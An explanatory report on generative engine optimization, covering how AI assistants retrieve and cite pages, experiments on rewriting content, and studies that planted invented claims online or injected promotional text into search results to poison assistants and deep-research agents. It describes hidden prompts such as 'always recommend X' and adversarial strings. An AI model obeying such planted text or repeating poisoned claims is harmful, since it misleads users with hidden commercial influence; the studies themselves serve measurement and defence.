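# Should AI assistants disclose when cited sources were optimized to be cited by AI?

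## What does it mean to optimize a page for AI answers?

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of changing or placing web content so that AI assistants are more likely to retrieve, cite or repeat it. Here, an AI assistant is a chatbot or AI search product that searches the web, writes one answer and links to sources, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity or Google's AI Overviews. GEO grew out of search engine optimization (SEO), the practice of getting a page near the top of search results. Companies pay for GEO because shoppers now ask assistants questions. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, cites a Salesforce survey in which 39% of 8,350 shoppers across 21 countries used AI for finding products and related tasks.

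Companies that run assistants can treat optimized sources (pages that have undergone GEO, whether or not their content is true) like any other page, tell the reader they were optimized, or try to detect them and give them less weight. Which option makes sense depends a good deal on what "optimized" covers, which ranges from tidier headings to invented reviews.

### How an assistant answers with sources

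An assistant searches the web for only some requests. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, the model searches when a request depends on current or changing information, such as news, prices or details of a particular product. It answers from its training when the request concerns settled facts or creative writing.

When an assistant does search, it often changes the user's words first, so publishers compete for queries they cannot see. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries, reviews the first results and may then send narrower ones. For example, if a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then for "CHS-114 conference 2025", a phrase the researcher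 never typed. ChatGPT can also draw on saved memories. If a user who once mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, it may search for vegan ones. Google has a similar step, "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related searches at once. A question about a lawn full of weeds might become separate searches for the best herbicides, for chemical-free removal and for prevention.

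The assistant's search system next retrieves candidate pages. Google's AI features retrieve theirs from the ordinary Search index, using its core ranking systems. Most candidates then drop out. Recent versions of Claude's search tool let the model write and run code to filter the results before it reads them. *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cited just 3.1% of 3,554 pages it had retrieved.

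A model then writes the answer from what remains. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow in which one model summarizes each source and another composes a single response from the summaries, so a publisher's wording may be rewritten twice before anyone reads it. Last, the assistant attaches citations, which are links that present a page as the source of a passage. A citation in Claude's tool can give the reader the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of its text, but it has no field for who owns the page or what the owner sells.

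Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, writes the chain as a product of probabilities. For a page *s*:

Pr(*s* cited) = Pr(a search runs) × Pr(*s* retrieved, given a search) × Pr(*s* cited, given retrieval)

Any of these factors can be small. In one set of tests that Martinez reports, ChatGPT ran no web search in 57.8% of repetitions. At that rate, a page that turned up in half of all searches, and was cited in half of those, would be cited in only about one answer in ten.

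The formula also separates two effects of GEO. Wen and colleagues distinguish between text that helps a page match more of the queries an assistant might send and text that influences the answer once the model has the page. Academic experiments have mostly assumed retrieval and studied the influence on the answer. Commercial GEO firms can't assume their pages will be retrieved, so they work on both. Laboratory results about GEO therefore usually cover only part of what these firms do.

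### Where the name came from

Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term "generative engine optimization" (GEO) in a 2023 paper, which also tested nine ways of rewriting a page. They sided with publishers. Assistants that answer directly may reduce visits to websites, and website owners have little control over how an assistant presents their material. GEO was meant to give them back some of that control.

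Soon afterwards, Schneier on Security's *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization* (2024) took a much more critical view under another label, large-language-model optimization (LLMO), describing it as "the incipient industry of manipulating AI-generated material to serve clients' interests." Other names followed, and Nielsen's *GEO Guidelines* lists six acronyms, including AEO (answer engine optimization), before settling on GEO largely because most people already use it. Google (2026), in a guide published on May 15, says that all of this is still SEO.

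### From better headings to invented reviews

The mildest form of GEO is clearer writing and structure. Nielsen recommends descriptive headings, a short list of key points at the top, a table of pros and cons, and a section of questions with direct answers. He calls these tips speculative and notes that they mostly also make a page easier for people to use. Google's guide recommends paragraphs, sections and headings too, but for the sake of human readers, and tells publishers they don't need to rewrite anything specially for AI systems. Disclosing that a cited page has good headings would probably be of little use to a reader.

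A more troublesome grade is commercial content that a seller publishes mainly to win citations. Its best-known form is the self-promotional list, which Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis* defines as a "best of" roundup in which a brand ranks itself first and lists competitors below. The format suits assistants because so many users ask which product is best, and Nielsen reports a consultant's observation that AI answers often draw on "Top N" lists and comparison tables. Allsopp (2025), in *Do Self-Promotional "Best" Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, examined 26,283 URLs that ChatGPT had used as sources for early-stage shopping questions and other broad queries. Recently updated "best X" lists were the most prominent page type, and some of them ranked their own publishers first. Allsopp works for Ahrefs, which sells SEO tools, and Peec AI sells AI search analytics, so both have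 a stake in the topic, though anyone can easily confirm that such lists exist.

The problem with a self-promotional list is that the company publishing it chose the criteria and the competitors. Everything in the list can still be accurate, including the prices, the features and even the company's first place.

The most extreme cases involve fabricated or disguised sources. Wen and colleagues give as examples made-up statistics, fake endorsements and instructions addressed to the model, such as "always recommend X." They also cite a Microsoft report of hidden prompts inside "Summarize with AI" links, which were meant to steer assistants toward particular companies. Their other case, recorded by an OECD monitor of AI incidents, took place in China in 2026, where language models allegedly recommended fictitious or low-quality products after a campaign of this kind. *Humanity's Last Choice*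 (2026) reviews research in which an algorithm searches for a string of text to add to a product description so that a model will rank the product higher.

The borders between these grades are not sharp, since, as Wen and colleagues note, honest and dishonest practitioners pursue the same goal and differ in the limits they accept. Adding statistics to a page belongs to the mild grade if the numbers are real and to the worst if someone invented them, and the edited sentence may look the same either way. Martinez proposes four tests for the border between optimization and manipulation:

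- whether the facts and their qualifications remain true after the edit;
- whether a reader could verify the statistics, reviews and references;
- whether the page informs people, with no hidden commands to a model;
- whether it discloses its commercial intent and treats competitors fairly.

A seller's own "best of" list might pass the first three. Whether it passes the fourth depends on what the reader sees. Someone who opens the list sees the seller's logo at the top and can infer that the seller has an interest in the ranking, but someone who reads only the assistant's answer may see just a product name and a small link.

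### Why one answer hides the origin of a claim

A page of search results keeps its sources separate. Each result has its own title, address and extract, paid placements are labeled, and the reader chooses one and goes to the publisher's site. An AI assistant chooses and reads the sources itself, then answers in its own words. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes the difficulty as one of roles, because the same assistant may make a claim, name the authority for it and describe the evidence behind it. On an ordinary results page, different parties do those jobs.

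The rewriting also removes cues people use to judge a speaker. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) put 10,000 questions three times each to Reddit Answers, a search feature that condenses Reddit forum discussions into one response. Comments written from personal experience were less likely to be selected than formal or directive ones. The final rewriting further weakened the personal voice, with a sharp decline in first-person singular wording. So "I ran this for two years and it kept crashing" tends to become a general remark about reliability. Rewriting also helps planted testimonials by removing the odd phrasing or excess enthusiasm that might have given them away on the forum.

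Tone also changes when an AI system searches the web. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real search queries through several systems and counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These words were 40% rarer when a GPT model searched the web than when it answered from memory, and 60% rarer in Google's AI Overviews. This comparison is between AI answers, so it does not prove that they sound surer than the pages they draw on. But it suggests that the wording gives readers little warning when a source is weak.

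Citations repair some of this because readers can follow the links, but a link is a poor guide to how much a source contributed. Martinez observes that an assistant may cite a page without using it, paraphrase a page without linking to it, or base the whole structure of an answer on one source. Huang and colleagues found that Wikipedia systematically contributed more to the summaries than its share of the citations would suggest, and social media contributed less. A cited page may also fail to support the answer. In 2023, Liu and colleagues audited four early products, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, and found that 74.5% of citations supported the statement they accompanied. The products have changed since, but OpenAI still advises users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer. Wen and colleagues add that links show only the pages the system selected, so a reader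 who checks every link still cannot see which alternatives it retrieved and dropped.

### Three facts an assistant could disclose

People who call for "disclosure" in AI answers may want any of three facts disclosed, and readers could not reliably infer the other two from a label for one.

**Payment to the assistant** means that someone gave money to the company that runs the assistant. Advertising in ChatGPT is the clearest current case. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, from the advertising industry body NAI, describes ads that appear outside the main response and carry a sponsored label, such as a Volkswagen ad below an answer in May 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads do not change the answers. Suppose the answer above such an ad cites only a government crash-test page that nobody has edited in years. The company has been paid for the ad, but the cited page has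 nothing to sell and nobody has optimized it.

An interested source is one whose publisher gains if readers believe or act on what it states. A manufacturer's 2012 page that calls its own boiler efficient is an interested source, even though the manufacturer paid no assistant and wrote the page a decade before AI answers existed. A review site that earns a commission on each purchase is also an interested source, even though it doesn't sell the product itself.

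Optimization as such means that someone shaped the page for AI systems. A volunteer who keeps a website on edible mushrooms might break long articles into questions and answers, hoping that assistants will pick up the warnings about poisonous lookalikes. This is by definition generative engine optimization (GEO), though the volunteer pays nobody and earns nothing, and readers are probably better off.

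A business can also pay to appear in AI answers without paying the company behind the assistant. In a scenario from Wen and colleagues, a chair retailer hires a GEO firm to optimize content so that its products show up when someone asks ChatGPT for the best office chair. The company behind the assistant may not know about the arrangement. A notice reading "this answer contains no paid placement" would be accurate but would still mislead the reader.

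These facts also differ in who can know them. The company that runs an assistant knows who pays it. Readers can often tell a publisher's commercial interest from what its site sells, though a hired forum poster can hide such an interest. Whether a page was optimized depends partly on why somebody wrote it the way they did, and the publisher may be the only one who knows that.

### The payroll list

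Suppose the owner of a ten-person firm asks an assistant for the best payroll software for a business of that size. The assistant searches, writes a few paragraphs of advice and cites a list of ten products. The list was published by a payroll vendor that ranked its own product first.

This case closely resembles real ones. *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, gives "best payroll software" as an example of a search where the site that published the list mentions itself first.

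Even if nobody paid the assistant, the vendor clearly has an interest, since it gains a customer if the owner follows the ranking. It is less certain whether the list counts as an optimized source. Its format fits the advice that GEO consultants give, but a marketing team could have written the same page years ago to rank in Google. The ranking may also be correct, since the vendor's product could be the best one for a business with ten employees.

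The assistant may not repeat the ranking. Research published by Search Engine Journal found that when business-to-business brands put themselves first in their own lists, Google's AI features may cite the list yet leave its publisher out of the recommendation about 69% of the time, in favor of established market leaders. If that happened here, the owner would see the vendor's name only in the link. The vendor would still have chosen which nine rivals its page described to the model, and how.

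## What gets a page cited, and does rewriting it help?

GEO consultants often recommend adding statistics or an FAQ to a page because they assume that assistants favor certain kinds of text. That assumption goes back to experiments from 2023, in which simple rewriting made a page much more prominent in AI answers. Later tests support it less well, and most suggest that a page's subject, and whether the assistant's search finds the page at all, matter more than its style.

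### The first experiments

An AI answer has no ranked list of results, so Aggarwal and colleagues needed another way to measure how prominent a source is. Their basic measure of a page's visibility is the share of the answer that cites it:

visibility = (words in the sentences that cite the page) ÷ (words in all sentences of the answer)

If two pages support the same sentence, each is credited with half its words. Suppose an answer has five sentences of 20 words each. A page that is the only source for one sentence, and shares another with a second page, has a visibility of (20 + 10) ÷ 100, or 30%. A second version of the measure gives more weight to early sentences. It multiplies the word count of each sentence that cites the page by e^(−p/n), where p is the sentence's position and n is the number of sentences. In the example above, the first sentence then counts about 2.2 times as much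 as the last.

The main experiment used 1,000 test questions. For each one, Aggarwal and colleagues fetched the top five Google results and had GPT-3.5 write an answer from them. They then picked one of the five pages at random and had a language model rewrite it in nine ways. Some rewrites added material, such as statistics, quotations, references to credible sources or keywords from the question. Others mainly changed the style, for instance by making the text simpler, more fluent or more authoritative.

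On the position-adjusted measure, an unedited page had a visibility of 19.3%, roughly the 20% expected if five sources shared visibility equally. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41% and the basis for the paper's headline figure of "up to 40%". Adding statistics raised it to 25.2%, and adding references raised it to 24.6%. An authoritative tone raised it only to 21.3%, which the team did not count as a significant improvement, and stuffing the page with keywords lowered it to 17.7%. On Perplexity, adding quotations increased visibility by about a fifth.

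The tests behind these gains always gave the model the same five pages, so they could not show whether rewriting a page makes it drop out of the search results. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) says that using a fixed set of sources is still the standard way to compare rewriting methods.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tried rewriting all five pages at once. Adding references raised the visibility of the page Google had ranked fifth by 115%, while the top-ranked page lost 30%. Because the pages shared a single answer, the gains at the bottom came partly from the top-ranked page's loss, though the researchers saw the result as good news for small publishers.

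### Learning an engine's preferences

Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, replaced hand-picked rewriting methods with rules that software infers from an engine's answers. Their system, AutoGEO, starts with thousands of questions, each with five candidate documents. For each question, it finds the two documents whose visibility differs most. A language model explains the difference, and further prompts condense the explanations into short insights, merge these into candidate rules and remove the vague or spurious ones. One surviving rule resembles ordinary editorial advice and begins "Cover the topic comprehensively".

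AutoGEO can then prompt a strong model to rewrite a page according to the rules. It can also train a small model to rewrite pages, rewarding it for raising a page's visibility, following the rules and keeping the original meaning. The small model costs less than 1% as much to run.

AutoGEO raised visibility more than the 2023 methods of Aggarwal and colleagues did. On research questions, with a small Gemini model writing the answers, AutoGEO raised visibility from 20% to 44%, while the best of the earlier methods, improving fluency, reached 28%. With Claude 3 Haiku writing the answers, AutoGEO raised it from 20% to only 31%. The rules for Gemini, GPT and Claude overlapped by about 80%, but the rules for shopping questions overlapped with those for general questions by only 35–40%. A page rewritten for one kind of question may therefore suit another kind less well.

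Wu and colleagues call their approach cooperative because it mostly preserved the quality of the answers. One exception was research questions with Claude, where a precision score for faithfulness to the sources fell from 97% to 85%. As in 2023, the rewritten page was always one of the five that the model read.

### Stricter tests of rewriting

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, found much less benefit from rewriting. They tested nine rewriting methods, most of them from the 2023 paper, on more than 16,000 documents, including product listings, book descriptions and news articles. They measured whether the model cited a page earlier after the rewrite. With GPT-4o mini writing the answers, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a statistically significant gain, all in product recommendation. Some rewrites did harm. Adding statistics moved ordinary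 web pages down by half a place on average, and texts for debate questions by 0.8 of a place. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method helped significantly, and all of them moved retail products down.

Part of the disagreement with Aggarwal and colleagues comes from how the studies measured visibility, since a page can fill more of an answer without appearing any earlier in it. Puerto and colleagues also found that rewriting a page had much less effect than changing its position in the text the model reads. When they placed a retail listing first in that text, the model cited it 2.77 places earlier on average. The best rewriting method, which puts a summary for the model at the top of the page, gained 0.36 of a place.

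They then let more and more sellers use the same method. The first adopters gained, but the average gain shrank steadily as others joined and approached zero once every seller was using it. This is almost inevitable, since ten products can't all move up the same list. A seller may still have to keep paying for GEO to avoid falling behind, so in a competitive market most cited pages may be optimized without any of them gaining much.

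Rewriting did better in a newer experiment. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, published pages for 80 fictional brands and asked current versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to rank six versions of each brand's product. All six had the same specifications and almost the same price. One used plain template text, and each of the other five was rewritten with a different method. One of these methods, CORE, adds text to a page and repeatedly revises it based on how an engine ranks the result. CORE's version came first for 66–76% of the brands, and every rewriting method beat the template text on average on all three engines.

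That is strong evidence that wording can affect which page an engine prefers when the facts are the same. It is weaker evidence about the ordinary web. Template text is easy to beat, CORE had been tuned on feedback from ChatGPT itself, and the engines were given the pages' addresses, so they didn't have to find them. The result also depended on the setup. When Kong and colleagues gave Gemini the links in either of two fixed orders, CORE's share of first places fell from 82.5% to below 30%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same text directly instead of through web pages, ranked the template version first most often and CORE's version last on average.

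The same experiment shows how easily rewriting can introduce made-up claims. The instructions for the "statistics" method allow hypothetical data, and an automated checker flagged all 80 product descriptions written with that method for numbers that the specifications did not support. One included an "18% improvement in heat retention."

### Putting the search step back

Rewriting a page so that a model is more likely to cite it could still make the page harder to find in search. Kim, Jeong and colleagues tested this in *SAGEO Arena* (2026), using a collection of 171,003 web pages and a full pipeline of search, reranking and answer writing. They took pages that had already reached the answer-writing model, rewrote them, put them back in the collection and repeated the search.

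On average, rewriting the body text lowered a page's chance of appearing in the first 20 search results by 9% and its chance of being cited by 6%. AutoGEO, which was clearly the best method when the sources were fixed, did worst here, lowering those chances by 36% and 22%. Its long rewrites diluted the words that people search for. Other methods replaced those words, for example changing "sleeping" to "somnolence". A rewrite can therefore help a page once the model has it and still lower its overall chance of being cited. Martinez argues that anyone making a practical claim about GEO must specify which of these effects they measured.

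These losses probably overstate the harm on commercial assistants. The main test used a search system that matches exact words. When Kim and colleagues tried one that matches by meaning, AutoGEO's loss in the first 20 results shrank from 36% to 2%. Every test page also started among the ten that the model received, so at that stage rewriting had no chance to bring a page into that group, though it could push one out.

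Rewriting only the title, headings and descriptive fields worked better, raising the chance of appearing in the first 20 results by 22% but citations by only 2%.

### Relevance counts for more than style

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with one real web paragraph for each side. They counted how often the model's answer agreed with each paragraph.

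Changes that might impress a human reader, such as adding scientific references or using a more objective tone, had little effect or made a paragraph less persuasive to the models. A much cruder edit, adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question, made the models' answers agree with the paragraph substantially more often. The models were early ones, including LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, and the researchers left out web addresses and dates, so the models had little information about who had published a claim. The result fits the later finding that citations follow relevance, but it doesn't prove that today's models are equally easy to sway.

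*Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 949 pages that an engine had retrieved but not cited with pages it had cited for the same question. In 65.5% of the pairs, the uncited page lacked what the question called for, such as a page about UK tax dates when the question was about US deadlines. In another 23.6%, the uncited page had technical faults, such as text that the system could not extract. Poor presentation accounted for only 5.4%, partly because a page could be put in that category only after passing the checks for relevance and technical faults.

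Rewriting a page to supply what it lacks can make it much more likely to be cited. Tian and colleagues built AgentGEO, a tool that diagnoses each page separately and changes about 5% of its content. It raised the citation rate from 57% to 80% in their simulated engine, and from 39% to 48% in a test where they told ChatGPT to open the pages. AutoGEO raised the overall rate in the simulation to 69%, but lowered it in five of ten topics.

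AgentGEO could not get some pages cited. For the query "best online machine learning courses", it added descriptions, prerequisites and learning outcomes to a university's course page, but the engine kept citing Coursera, a large online course platform. Tian and colleagues presume that Coursera's reputation was the reason, but they could not observe this directly.

### Whose pages do assistants cite?

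If reputation matters, assistants might also favor some kinds of publisher. In 2025, Chen, Koudas and two co-authors reported that AI search engines strongly favor third-party coverage, which marketers call earned media, over brands' own pages. Several later counts look similar at first sight. According to *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), news media, industry portals and social media together received about 69% of citations, and corporate sites 12.9%. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) reports that only 2.9% of 149,912 citations went to the website of the brand whose visibility the researchers were tracking.

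In the same set of 149,912 citations, 75.2% went to the commercial websites of other businesses, including the tracked brand's competitors. A single company owns only a few of the pages about its market, so its own site can receive a small share of citations even when the engine mostly cites sellers. On election questions, *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) found that press outlets, a category that includes paid coverage, received 46–61% of citations. Independent institutions such as government agencies received 1.4–3.0%, although they were among the dominant sources in ordinary Google results.

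Not all engines prefer third-party sources, either. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) asked several engines about home internet service in the United States. Internet providers' websites received 64% of ChatGPT's citations and 17% of Gemini's. The preference found in the earlier study may have depended on the engines and markets it covered.

### Comparing pages of the same website

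Chen and Koudas conducted the most thorough study so far of what gets real websites cited. It covers 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations, collected daily over 90 days in the summer of 2026. Most come from 651 questions about US home internet, a market with a few large brands. The rest come from 55 questions about software that helps architecture, engineering and construction firms write proposals, a market of small vendors.

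They compared each page only with other pages on the same website. Most earlier advice rests on comparisons between websites, which can easily mislead. For instance, *AI Answer Engine Citation Behavior An Empirical Analysis of the GEO16 Framework* (2025) concludes from an audit of business-software pages that metadata and structured data are crucial, but acknowledges that a brand's reputation could affect both a page's quality score and its citations.

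A small invented example shows the problem. A famous website and an obscure one have ten pages each:

| | Pages with an FAQ block | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Famous website | 8 pages, 20 citations each | 2 pages, 21 citations each |
| Obscure website | 2 pages, 4 citations each | 8 pages, 5 citations each |
| Average over both | 16.8 citations | 8.2 citations |

On each website, pages with an FAQ block are cited slightly less often than pages without one. When the two websites are combined, pages with an FAQ block seem to be cited twice as often, because most of them belong to the famous website. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The real data have a milder form of the same imbalance, with FAQ blocks on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% in the least-cited quarter.

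Chen and Koudas estimated the effect of five common recommendations in both ways:

| Practice | Citations, comparing across websites | Citations, comparing within a website |
|---|---|---|
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Faster page (per standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |
| Markup that labels content for machines | +7.5% | −5.3% |

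All the figures in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column are. FAQ blocks showed the same pattern in the second market, with +22.5% across websites and −1.9% within them.

Pages that matched the questions more closely did have more citations. Chen and Koudas used software that compares texts by meaning to find, for each page, the paragraph closest to any of the 651 questions. Pages whose best paragraph matched more closely by one standard deviation, a typical difference between pages, had 15.5% more citations than others on the same website. A closer match in the title was associated with 14.1% more. Both results passed five checks, including a correction for the number of features tested. No feature passed all five on the internet providers' own pages. On software vendors' own pages, a closer match in the title passed all five and was associated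 with 33.6% more citations.

The comparison covers only pages that the engines had cited at least twice, so it can't show whether an FAQ block helps a page get its first citations. It also compares pages within the same website, so it wouldn't detect a practice that raises citations across the whole site. The results are associations, since nobody added or removed FAQ blocks to see what happened.

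### What the search returns, and what the model remembers

Among pages of the same website, page features explained only 2.8% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited a page. To find out what else affected citations, Chen and Koudas sent the home-internet questions to the engines again and recorded the searches. ChatGPT cited only pages that its search had returned. On average, the search returned 26 pages per question and ChatGPT cited three of them. It cited 44% of the pages at the top of its own ranking and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20. How often the search returned a page and how often it put the page in the top five together explained 32% of the variation in citations.

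The large gap between 32% and 2.8% somewhat understates the role of content, because a page's content helps get it retrieved. Retrieval also comes just before citation, so it should predict citations well. In the software market, the figures were 30% and 10%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Much of what determines the search ranking remains unknown. A close match in meaning helped a page rank higher, but it explained only a small part of the order.

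Ranking well on Google was not enough to get a page cited. Of the pages that ChatGPT's search returned, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries, although about half came from websites that did appear there. When Chen and Koudas asked a question twice on the same day, the two sets of cited pages overlapped by only 15%, so whether a particular page appears in an answer depends partly on luck.

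What a model remembers about brands also affects its searches and recommendations. ChatGPT added a brand that the user had not mentioned to 28% of its search queries. In 46% of cases where an answer named a brand that was absent from the question, no cited page mentioned that brand. Chen and Koudas also gave the models fixed product profiles and changed only the brand names. Even when the prompt explained that the names were random, the same profile reached ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

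All these figures come from small models that the researchers queried through APIs: GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Perplexity's Sonar. The apps most people use may search and choose sources differently. Sonar cited nothing in 96% of its answers, so the results mainly describe the other two models. The questions were written for organizations that use the researchers' monitoring platform, and may differ from what ordinary users ask.

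### What this means for disclosure

Suppose the payroll vendor's list has an FAQ block, a summary box and machine-readable markup. An assistant could notice these and tell the reader that the page was optimized for AI. That might well be true, but many readers would take it to mean that the optimization got the page cited, which is doubtful on the current evidence. The page may have been cited because its title closely matched the owner's question, and an independent reviewer's page could have the same title.

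Matching the question is also the hardest kind of optimization to object to, whether the publisher is a payroll vendor or the volunteer with the mushroom website. If assistants labeled every page that does this, they would label many of the most relevant sources. If they labeled only pages with visible signs such as FAQ blocks, the labels would mostly reflect publishers' habits. They could also miss a page optimized with a method like CORE, which might show none of those signs even though its wording had determined its ranking.

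Labels on citations would also miss some commercial influence. When a model recommends a brand from its training data, there may be no page to label. None of these experiments covers companies that plant posts or pay for mentions on other websites, where readers would mainly be concerned about the company's hidden interest in the text.

"This page shows signs of optimization" is therefore a much safer claim for an assistant to make than "this page is here because it was optimized." The first needs evidence only about the page, but to support the second, the company running the assistant would have to show that its system would probably not have cited the page without the changes. It could test this by running the same search with an unoptimized version, but usually only the publisher has one.

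## Can a company buy its way into AI answers?

A company can often buy a citation, sometimes within hours, if few other pages cover the subject. Buying a recommendation for a product that competes with well-known brands looks much harder. Most of the evidence comes from researchers, journalists and marketers who published invented information online and checked which assistants repeated it.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University in China, is the largest of these tests and covers ten assistants. Four (ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity) serve mainly the English-language web, and the other six are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Baidu's Wenxin and ByteDance's Doubao.

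### Where assistants look, and who can post there

In March 2026 the Fudan team put 120 questions to each assistant and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites. The share of citations that went to the 20 most-cited websites ranged from 20.5% for DeepSeek to 70.8% for Wenxin. Some assistants also cited their owners' websites unusually often. About a quarter of Wenxin's citations went to sites of its owner, Baidu, nearly 14 times the share those sites received from other assistants.

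On average, eight of the ten websites an assistant cited most accepted material from ordinary users, although the pages it cited there were not necessarily user posts. To test how hard it was to join and post, the team tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing sites and publish up to 20 harmless posts per account. Fifteen sites had low or medium barriers to both joining and posting. Eighteen reviewed posts within minutes or with no visible delay. Reddit was easy to join but hard to post on, because it requires new users to build a reputation and its communities are strict about deleting posts.

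So the company that runs an assistant controls which websites it cites, while other companies control who can write on them.

### Links and claims

In April the team published 27 articles on nine publishing sites. They covered an invented engineering concept called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented ergonomic keyboard, and a real question that people had already discussed at length, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Every article contained markers, which are made-up names or figures that the team had not found in any earlier search or AI answer. One marker was a 94.7% reduction in a fuel-tank fault. The team then questioned all ten assistants daily for a week and calculated two measures:

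citation rate = answers that link to a planted page ÷ all answers

marker rate = answers that contain a planted marker ÷ all answers

An answer can contain a marker without linking to the page it came from.

Eight of the ten assistants, including all four English-language ones, cited the invented concept within seven days. The rates below count an assistant's answers on a topic only from the day it first cited a planted page:

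| Planted topic | Citation rate | Marker rate | Assistants that cited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 62.9% | 32.2% | 8 of 10 |
| Invented keyboard | 36.4% | 4.7% | 3 of 10 |
| Opinion on junior programmers | 18.8% | 3.5% | 3 of 10 |

These figures leave out the days before the first citation and any assistant that never cited the topic. Across all topics and assistants over the whole week, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a planted page and 7.5% contained a marker.

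The two measures differ most for the keyboard. Of the 31 answers that cited a planted page about it, at least 27 repeated none of its distinctive claims. On the invented concept, Perplexity cited a planted page in 37% of its answers but never repeated a marker, while Doubao repeated one in 66%. A keyboard maker who had paid for these articles would have gained some links, but few readers would have seen the sales claims without clicking. If an assistant put a warning on every such link, many warnings would be about pages that had contributed little to the answer, and claims that appeared without a link would have no warning.

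The gap was much smaller in a follow-up with ten more invented topics, including a toy, a snack shop and a theme park. Of its 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted page and 28.8% contained a marker. Even for an invented smart-home device, the rates were fairly close, at 22.4% and 16.7%. One possible reason is competition, since an assistant can use many other pages to answer a question about which keyboard to buy. Liu and colleagues caution that the subject, the amount of existing material and the kind of question all changed together in the main test, so they cannot say which weakened the effect.

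DeepSeek did not cite a planted page in either test. One of the ten follow-up topics also failed on every assistant, apparently because they misread its name.

The publishing site mattered a great deal. The team wrote five matched pairs of articles about little-known travel destinations and put one article from each pair on a site that assistants often cite. That article surfaced first in all five pairs. On rarely cited sites, the best result took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog earned no citations within a week. Publishing more on a single well-cited site seemed to help. One post earned 24 citations and 20 posts earned 128, but the comparison is rough because each quantity involved a different invented topic.

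The team deleted its planted articles after eleven days, but Doubao was still citing them four days later.

### What $14 bought

Liu and colleagues also bought GEO from a vendor. They posed as researchers who wanted more visibility for a publication, supplied a made-up imaging technique, and paid $14 for the cheapest option. Within 28 minutes the vendor had published 13 posts on five Chinese websites, using accounts whose earlier posts covered unrelated businesses. Within another hour, Doubao had cited one of the posts and repeated some of its made-up details.

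This was a single purchase, aimed at one assistant, on a subject with no competing pages. It shows that the service can work, but not how often. Doubao's answer linked to an article on Sohu, a large Chinese web portal, and readers could not tell from the link that a customer had paid a vendor to place the article there.

The team found 13 companies that advertise GEO or closely related services. Entry prices ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month for companies selling in English, and from $280 a year to $1,130 a month for Chinese companies. Most offered to monitor AI answers and to write or rewrite content, and fewer offered to spread posts across other websites. Their client numbers, which reach "800+", are self-reported.

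Some vendors promise more than the experiments support. One provider told China's state broadcaster, CCTV, that it guaranteed a top-three place on any AI platform (China Media Project, 2026). According to the same report, three months of GEO services on Chinese shopping sites cost 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765). The Fudan team could not get any citations from DeepSeek, which makes a guarantee covering every platform hard to believe.

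The research firm iiMedia estimated China's GEO market at 34.9 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025, up 67% in a year, and forecast that it would nearly triple in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*. This spending presumably includes plenty of ordinary editing and monitoring, so it is a poor measure of how much deception reaches readers.

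### Research agents and forum posts

Some assistants offer a "deep research" mode, in which an agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Running many searches may not dilute a single planted page much. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, a 2026 Cornell Tech study by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, found that the searches often return the same few forum threads and videos. They ran 176 questions, in 11 groups of related questions, through three open research agents: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. User-generated content made up 17–23% of the pages retrieved. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions about comparing products.

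The team's software intercepted search results on their way to the agent, so nothing was posted on the real web. It added about 13 words promoting an invented business or product to the extract from one frequently retrieved page. If the search did not return that page, the software changed nothing. With Co-STORM, the search returned the page in 60.6% of runs, and the invented business or product appeared in about half of the reports from those runs, or 30.7% of all Co-STORM reports. It appeared in 37.1% of all STORM reports and 21.7% of all OmniThink reports.

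The results for product comparisons resemble those for the Fudan keyboard. When STORM's search returned the altered page, its report cited the page 73% of the time but named the invented product only 18% of the time. These percentages are based on few runs. STORM never recommended an invented cryptocurrency, but it named an invented roadside-assistance service every time it retrieved the page.

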